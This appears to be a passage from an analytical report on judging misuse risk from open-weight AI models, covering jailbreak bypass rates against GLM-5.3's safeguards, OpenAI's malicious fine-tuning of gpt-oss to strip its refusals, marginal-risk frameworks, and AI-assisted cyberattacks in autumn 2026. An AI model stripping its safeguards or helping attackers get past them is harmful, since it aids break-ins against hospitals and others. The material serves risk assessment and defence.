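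The results don't cover Z.ai's own service either, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. It warns that tests of Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards. Any company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters. According to The Next Web, the French AI company Mistral has published one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images. A service with a good filter might block requests that the model alone would answer.

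GLM-5.3's safeguards also gave way to prompts. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even 64% offers little protection against a persistent user. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.64)^3 ≈ 95%

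A bypass rate measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, not how often their attacks would work. Fasano and colleagues conclude that weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 make much more help available to attackers, and that conclusion needs separate evidence of what the model can do. They have some, because GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in their other tests. If it had been unable to build exploits, bypassing its safeguards 100% of the time would have mattered much less.

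Anthropic's comparison also covers only its own closed-weight models. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two other closed-weight models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### SaferAI's unfinished comparison

SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, but could not finish the cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because of its refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch.

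This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. Most likely, the two organisations made different kinds of requests. Capability benchmarks usually present a technical task without saying that the user means harm, as CAISI did in the ten exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted. An honest summary could therefore say that GLM-5.2 refuses most cyber requests or that it refuses none, so it needs to describe the requests to be accurate.

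The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7, so that benchmark can't support the cyber comparison with that model. The claim could still rest on GPT-5.5's cyber results or on other tests of Opus 4.7. Scoring Opus 4.7's refusals as zeros would have put GLM-5.2 far ahead of it in cyber, although the next version, Opus 4.8, beat GLM-5.2 on both of CAISI's cyber benchmarks.

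Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps everyone can be more useful to attackers than a stronger one that refuses them. This holds only if the weaker model is capable enough to give attackers meaningful help, and counting refusals doesn't measure that.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what the model could do if someone removed its refusals and trained it for harm. Wallace and colleagues observe that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker may alter.

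The researchers therefore acted as the attacker, using what they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI tested refusal and capability separately. It first trained a version of the model that almost never refused, which did not lower the model's score on general science questions. It then trained the model further in each domain, with a web browser for biology and with capture-the-flag challenges for cyber. Comparing the non-refusing model with the released one shows how much capability the refusals had hidden, and comparing it with the specialised models shows what the extra training added.

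For biology, the researchers compared the result with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed-weight o3 trained not to refuse. For cyber, they compared only against o3, and they used the public version because it refused just 0.7% of the time.

OpenAI's four internal biology tests covered practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, mistakes in laboratory procedures, the long-form threat questions, and failed experiments. For TroubleshootingBench, the test on failed experiments, scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. SecureBio provided four outside tests (HPCT, MBCT, VCT and WCB), and Reflection later used the same families of test for Beam. The table shows how gpt-oss did after its specialised training.

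| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form threat questions | Worse | About level with all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
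| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Level, with no successes | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Extra training did not bring the model up to expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created data for that skill. gpt-oss scored closer to o3 on SecureBio's tests than on OpenAI's own. Its lead over DeepSeek is less certain because the question sets were small (200 questions in MBCT, 101 in VCT and 70 in WCB). SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it has no results for those models.

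Cyber was different because the released gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The specialised training raised it by less than the margin of error. The browser hardly helped, as the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something that moved the task forward in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

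The researchers also estimated what persistence could achieve. The formula used earlier for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem often fails in the same way each time. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with an extra exponent, α:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the formula for independent attempts. When α is 0.5, 100 attempts are only as effective as 10 independent ones. They fitted the formula to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

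OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. It decided to release the weights partly because of this finding.

### How far to trust the worst-case result

OpenAI gave none of the competing open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore exaggerates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the others. OpenAI still concluded that the release added little risk, and this conclusion is stronger because the bias ran against it. Unequal training can't explain the results on TroubleshootingBench, however, where even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models.

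The unequal treatment matters more for judging how dangerous open-weight models were in absolute terms, because the study gives a worst-case estimate for gpt-oss but none for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI partly allowed for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, but gpt-oss received other advantages besides browsing.

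Even for gpt-oss, "worst case" is an overstatement. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple agent software and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Restoring those texts might not have helped much. OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related training data, but it did no better on biology tests once OpenAI had trained it not to refuse. This evidence is only indirect, because o4-mini is a different model.

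OpenAI was also judging its own release. It chose the attacker's budget, most of the tests and the standard for acceptable risk, and a half-hearted attack would have made the model look safer. There is some reason to think the attempt was serious, since OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, published the approaches that failed, and brought in SecureBio for outside tests. It reasonably withheld the altered weights, which would have been useful to attackers, but this means outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same model. A developer could avoid this difficulty by giving a government institute secure access to the altered model. The attack would still draw on the developer's skill at training, but the tester would have no stake in the release.

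The scores are now out of date. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without hints, although OpenAI rated four of them easy. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step range. The finding that extra training barely improved cyber skill may also be out of date. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by changing only the post-training. The failures of gpt-oss suggest that its main limitation was weakness at long tasks. If so, specialised training could improve cyber skill more in newer models that handle long tasks well.

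The method is less dated than the scores, but the reports on Meta's Code World Model and Reflection's Beam and the model card for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 include no equivalent test. Meta chose to leave malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment. Reflection and Z.ai may have tested altered weights privately.

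## Judging misuse risk when tests are missing

A cyber or biology test measures what a model can do. Harm also requires someone who gets hold of the model, knows how to use it, overcomes the remaining obstacles and gets past the defences. An assessor without a test can still gather evidence about those steps. That evidence can narrow the range of plausible risk, but it can't show what the model can do.

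### From capability to harm

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access at once, but people differ in what they can do with them. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups. Ordinary users run the model with existing software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer.

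A threshold of concern needs to specify the attacker, because no test can settle whether a model is "dangerous" in general. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang recommends settling these before testing begins, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. To give an invented example, the threshold might be that three people with two years' security experience, $5,000 and a month could use the model to break into a small company with basic defences. A cyber range can provide evidence about whether a model meets that threshold.

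Attackers still face obstacles after a model gives them what they asked for. Someone with a working Firefox exploit has to get people to visit a web page, and someone with a correct laboratory protocol needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They also face defences such as patched software or the screening of DNA orders.

A rough formula shows how these steps combine:

expected incidents = attempts × chance of completing the technical step × chance of overcoming the other obstacles × chance of getting past the defences

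For example, 1,000 attempts with invented chances of 10%, 50% and 20% would result in 10 incidents. If a model doubled the chance of completing the technical step, there would be 20. If it added no skill but made attacks so much cheaper that people attempted five times as many, there would be 50. Defences that stopped half of the attacks now getting through would halve any of these totals.

Capability tests mainly inform the second factor, so a cheap model with unremarkable scores can still increase risk through the first. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models because they can't limit who uses the weights or where.

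### What a release adds

The formula gives total risk, but arguments about a particular release are usually about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The table includes the paper's answers for one threat, the use of open-weight models to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | What to establish | Answer for automated flaw-finding, February 2024 |
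|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws |
| Existing risk | What attackers can do without open-weight models | They already have automated tools for finding flaws |
| Existing defences | What already stops them | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open-weight models change | No known case of successful malicious use |
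| Ease of defence | How defenders can respond to the change | The same models can help them find flaws and spot attacks |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would overturn the answer | Defenders losing their better access to the best tools |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low at the time. But using the same framework, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models.

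They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself whether open-weight models increase risk. When a release comes without a biology test, an assessor can still describe the threat, the existing risk and the defences, but will have little to write for the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Writing "no evidence of marginal risk" there would be literally true but would mislead most readers.

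Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It is therefore only one input to a decision about release.

The choice of baseline causes more disagreement. Developers such as Meta and Reflection compared their models with other open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that these comparisons are useful but calls relying on them alone "a slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw the models that form the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" scenario.

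Suppose each release adds 10% to the existing risk, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. After ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original level, even though every developer truthfully reported a small increase. An assessment can catch this cumulative increase by making two comparisons, one with the best model already available and one with the level of risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* says that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so the second comparison should also account for changes in defence.

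### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with general benchmark scores but no cyber test results. An assessor finds 20 earlier models with similar general scores and learns that four of them exceeded the threshold of concern. The assessor therefore starts by assigning a 20% chance that the new model exceeds it too.

A cyber test exists that detects 80% of the models past the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models like this one, the test would give these results:

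| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the threshold | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Below the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the test flags the model, the chance that it is past the threshold rises to 160/240, or about 67%. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to 40/760, or about 5%. If nobody runs the test, the chance stays at the assessor's starting estimate of 20%. An honest report would present that figure as a starting estimate, not as a reason for reassurance or alarm.

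The starting estimate of four models out of 20 is uncertain. The interval method used earlier for cyber ranges gives an interval of about 6% to 44% for the true rate.

| Starting chance | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 34% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 44% | 86% | 15% |

Running the test would matter more than refining the starting estimate, because a flagged model with the lowest starting estimate is still more worrying than an unflagged model with the highest.

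Knowing how the developer trained the model can also change the starting estimate. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. Anyone who knew that had reason to start well above the estimate they would have made from general scores alone.

Open weights make a clean result less reassuring. The 80% detection rate might hold for the model as released, but an attacker can train it further. If the test would detect just half of the models that could pass the threshold after such training, a clean result would lower the chance only from 20% to 12%.

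The example also assumes that the test is missing for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose instead that half of all developers run the test privately, publish clean results and withhold bad ones. Then 90% of the models past the threshold would have no published result, compared with 55% of the others. A missing result would raise the chance that a model is past the threshold from 20% to about 29%. Assessors rarely know how often developers withhold results, so they can't calculate this adjustment for a real model. But it would raise the estimated risk unless developers were hiding good results.

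### Why to test before releasing the weights

A test is most useful when its result can still change a decision. A hypothetical example with the same model shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose releasing the model brings 30 units of benefit. If it is past the threshold, an open-weight release also does 100 units of harm, while a closed-weight release does only 20 because the developer notices the misuse and withdraws the model.

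| Policy | Open-weight release | Closed-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release without testing | 10 | 26 |
| Release only if the test doesn't flag the model | 18.8 | 22 |

For the open-weight model, testing first nearly doubles the expected value. For the closed-weight model, releasing without the test has a higher expected value than letting a flag block the release, because the developer can easily correct a mistake. In practice, a flag would still help that developer decide which safeguards to strengthen. Other numbers would give other results, but in general, it is worth spending more effort on tests before release when a mistake is harder to undo.

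A flag also doesn't force a developer to abandon the model. A developer that waits can still decide later whether to release it. Tse and colleagues list intermediate options, including staged release, access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users only. Z.ai used staged release for GLM-5.3.

### How much the lag protects

AISI treats the months by which open-weight models lag closed-weight ones as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed-weight models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. If nobody tests a new open-weight model's cyber capabilities, defenders don't know whether their preparation time has run out.

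Some commentators doubt that the delay is worth much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that freely available models had already made restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos pointless. That was premature for exploit development, where GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model that month, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) objects instead that keeping models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing the systems those actors attack. Both objections are compatible with AISI's advice to strengthen defences now.

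Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, went further in early October. He argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have led to more cyber incidents and accelerated the risk, but not caused a step change. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had, in his view, reached the level of Mythos, yet little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published its weights.

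Lambert was answering strong warnings. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers more reasonable than the other warnings.

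AISI's argument reveals a weakness in Lambert's comparison. GLM-5.3 arrived more than four months after Mythos Preview, and software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. September may have been calm because defenders had time to prepare, so it doesn't show what would have happened if GLM-5.3 had been released in April, before they had that time.

On 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the period as one of instability rather than catastrophe. He still thought people would muddle through, and cited the Firefox experiment as an example of how many things must go right for an attacker.

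Much of this dispute is about what "fine" and "disaster" mean. Neither word has an agreed threshold, so both sides could claim to have been right after almost any outcome short of a collapse. A prediction about the number of successful attacks on hospitals by a certain date would be easier to judge.

### What defenders gain

Cyber skill in an open-weight model also helps defenders. They can run the model on their own systems, adapt it, and use it to find flaws or respond to incidents without depending on a few companies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way during the July break-in. According to The Next Web, Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for flaws. Without a cyber test, both a model's danger and its value to defenders are therefore unknown.

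Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's own case only partly supports Delangue, because it is an AI company with expert staff, and its success doesn't show that a hospital could have done the same.

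Attackers can also tolerate less reliable models than defenders can. An attacker who can try again can use a tool that usually fails, but a defender who lets an unreliable tool change a live system may cause an outage. Zhang gives this as a reason why defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in the systems that most need protection. Dave Chismon, an official at the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reached a similar conclusion in September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace.

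This casts doubt on the assumption, in the 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Organisations with early access to closed-weight models still have that advantage, but many others don't. For them, an open-weight model may be the best tool available, if they have someone who can run it.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

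For most of the autumn, officials had evidence of a surge in newly discovered flaws but not of a matching surge in attacks. Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed such a rise in attacks, and on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), that experts still had not seen a comparable rise in exploitation.

But three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs an AI model through an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. They quickly search everything a target has exposed to the internet and try to exploit whatever they find. Some victims suffered outages, and others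 lost control of systems.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the officials wrote that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the framework getting the most attention was Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

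The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses was new, that the attacks were noisy enough for defenders to detect, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In terms of the formula above, attackers were making more attempts at lower cost rather than succeeding by new methods.

Evidence from industry is similar. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said many did well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent a target and very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent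 found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a common weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a database.

Kobie (2026) reports that by December some security companies were turning away clients because they lacked staff. Those companies blamed AI, but others in the industry disagreed.

### How far open weights explain the attacks

The NCSC's statement and Loui's account are strong evidence that criminals now use open-weight models in real attacks, so the "no known case" that Kapoor and colleagues recorded in 2024 is out of date. The same sources are weaker evidence that cheap models have helped attackers work faster and more often.

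These sources don't show how much of the rise in attacks open weights caused. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, and neither Martin nor Johnson reports how the attacks divide between the two. Johnson mentions DeepSeek as a model attackers can use, but doesn't identify the model in the Argentine attack. The frameworks also contribute, and an attacker could connect the same framework to a closed-weight model.

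Even a precise count of the models used in attacks would not show how many attacks happened only because open weights were available. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators find open-weight models in 90 of 150 attacks in a month. If 60 of those 90 attackers would otherwise have bought resold access and done the same damage, open weights added 30 attacks, or 20% of the total, even though the models were used in 60%.

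The timing of the rise is also weak evidence that GLM-5.3 caused it. Z.ai published the model's weights on 28 August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But offensive frameworks were circulating in the same months, and software makers were publishing record numbers of fixes that attackers could study. No public evidence links the rise to GLM-5.3. Loui's remark about older models suggests that many attackers didn't need GLM-5.3, which would mean it has added little so far. The remark could equally mean that attackers take months to adopt a new model and that the effect of GLM-5.3 is still to come.

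The November evidence partly supports Lambert's claim. Faster exploitation of known weaknesses looks much more like the acceleration he predicted than a disaster. But the rise had apparently begun by the time he wrote that little had changed, and the NCSC didn't announce it until late November. A month or two without a reported rise after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release was harmless. The count may also be incomplete, because defenders tend to miss quieter attacks.

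The attacks of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to the risk from stronger models. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 1 December, after two closed-weight models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open-weight models keep trailing closed-weight ones by four to seven months, people may be able to download a comparable model in the spring or early summer of 2027. None of this evidence concerns biology.

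### How to report a missing test

An assessment should name each important missing test and state why it is missing, which conclusions the available results can't support without it, and who could run it. This statement should include its date and the exact model version, because outside testers may run the test within weeks. It should appear in the summary as well as the methods section, since many readers see only the summary.

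The reason should come from the assessor's own statement. If the assessor gave none, the report should say that, and should label any suggested explanation as an inference. The other entries depend on the kind of test:

| Missing evidence | Conclusion left unsupported | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability test | How much the model could help someone break into systems | AISI, CAISI, Irregular and others, from the published weights |
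| Written biology test | Whether the model gives expert-level advice on dangerous pathogens | Any tester with access to SecureBio's questions |
| Trial with novices | Whether untrained people achieve more with the model | A research group with a laboratory and about a year |
| Test with refusals removed | What an attacker could get from altered weights | The developer, or a government institute with secure facilities |

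A result for a different question, such as a refusal rate, can't fill a gap in the table. An assessor can still give an estimate, as long as the report gives a range and explains where it came from.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 shows what is at stake in the wording. A careless summary, invented here, might have read:

> GLM-5.2 leads open models on standard coding benchmarks, and the published results raise no cybersecurity concerns.

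Both halves are defensible, and together they mislead. The published results raised no concerns because they included no cyber tests. A corrected version would read:

Z.ai's release material of 16 June 2026 gives coding, science and mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 but no cyber test results. We found no stated reason for the omission. The scores do not show how much the model could help an attacker. AISI, CAISI or a private security firm could test this using the published weights.

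CAISI published its own tests in July and found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed-weight model that Anthropic released in February.
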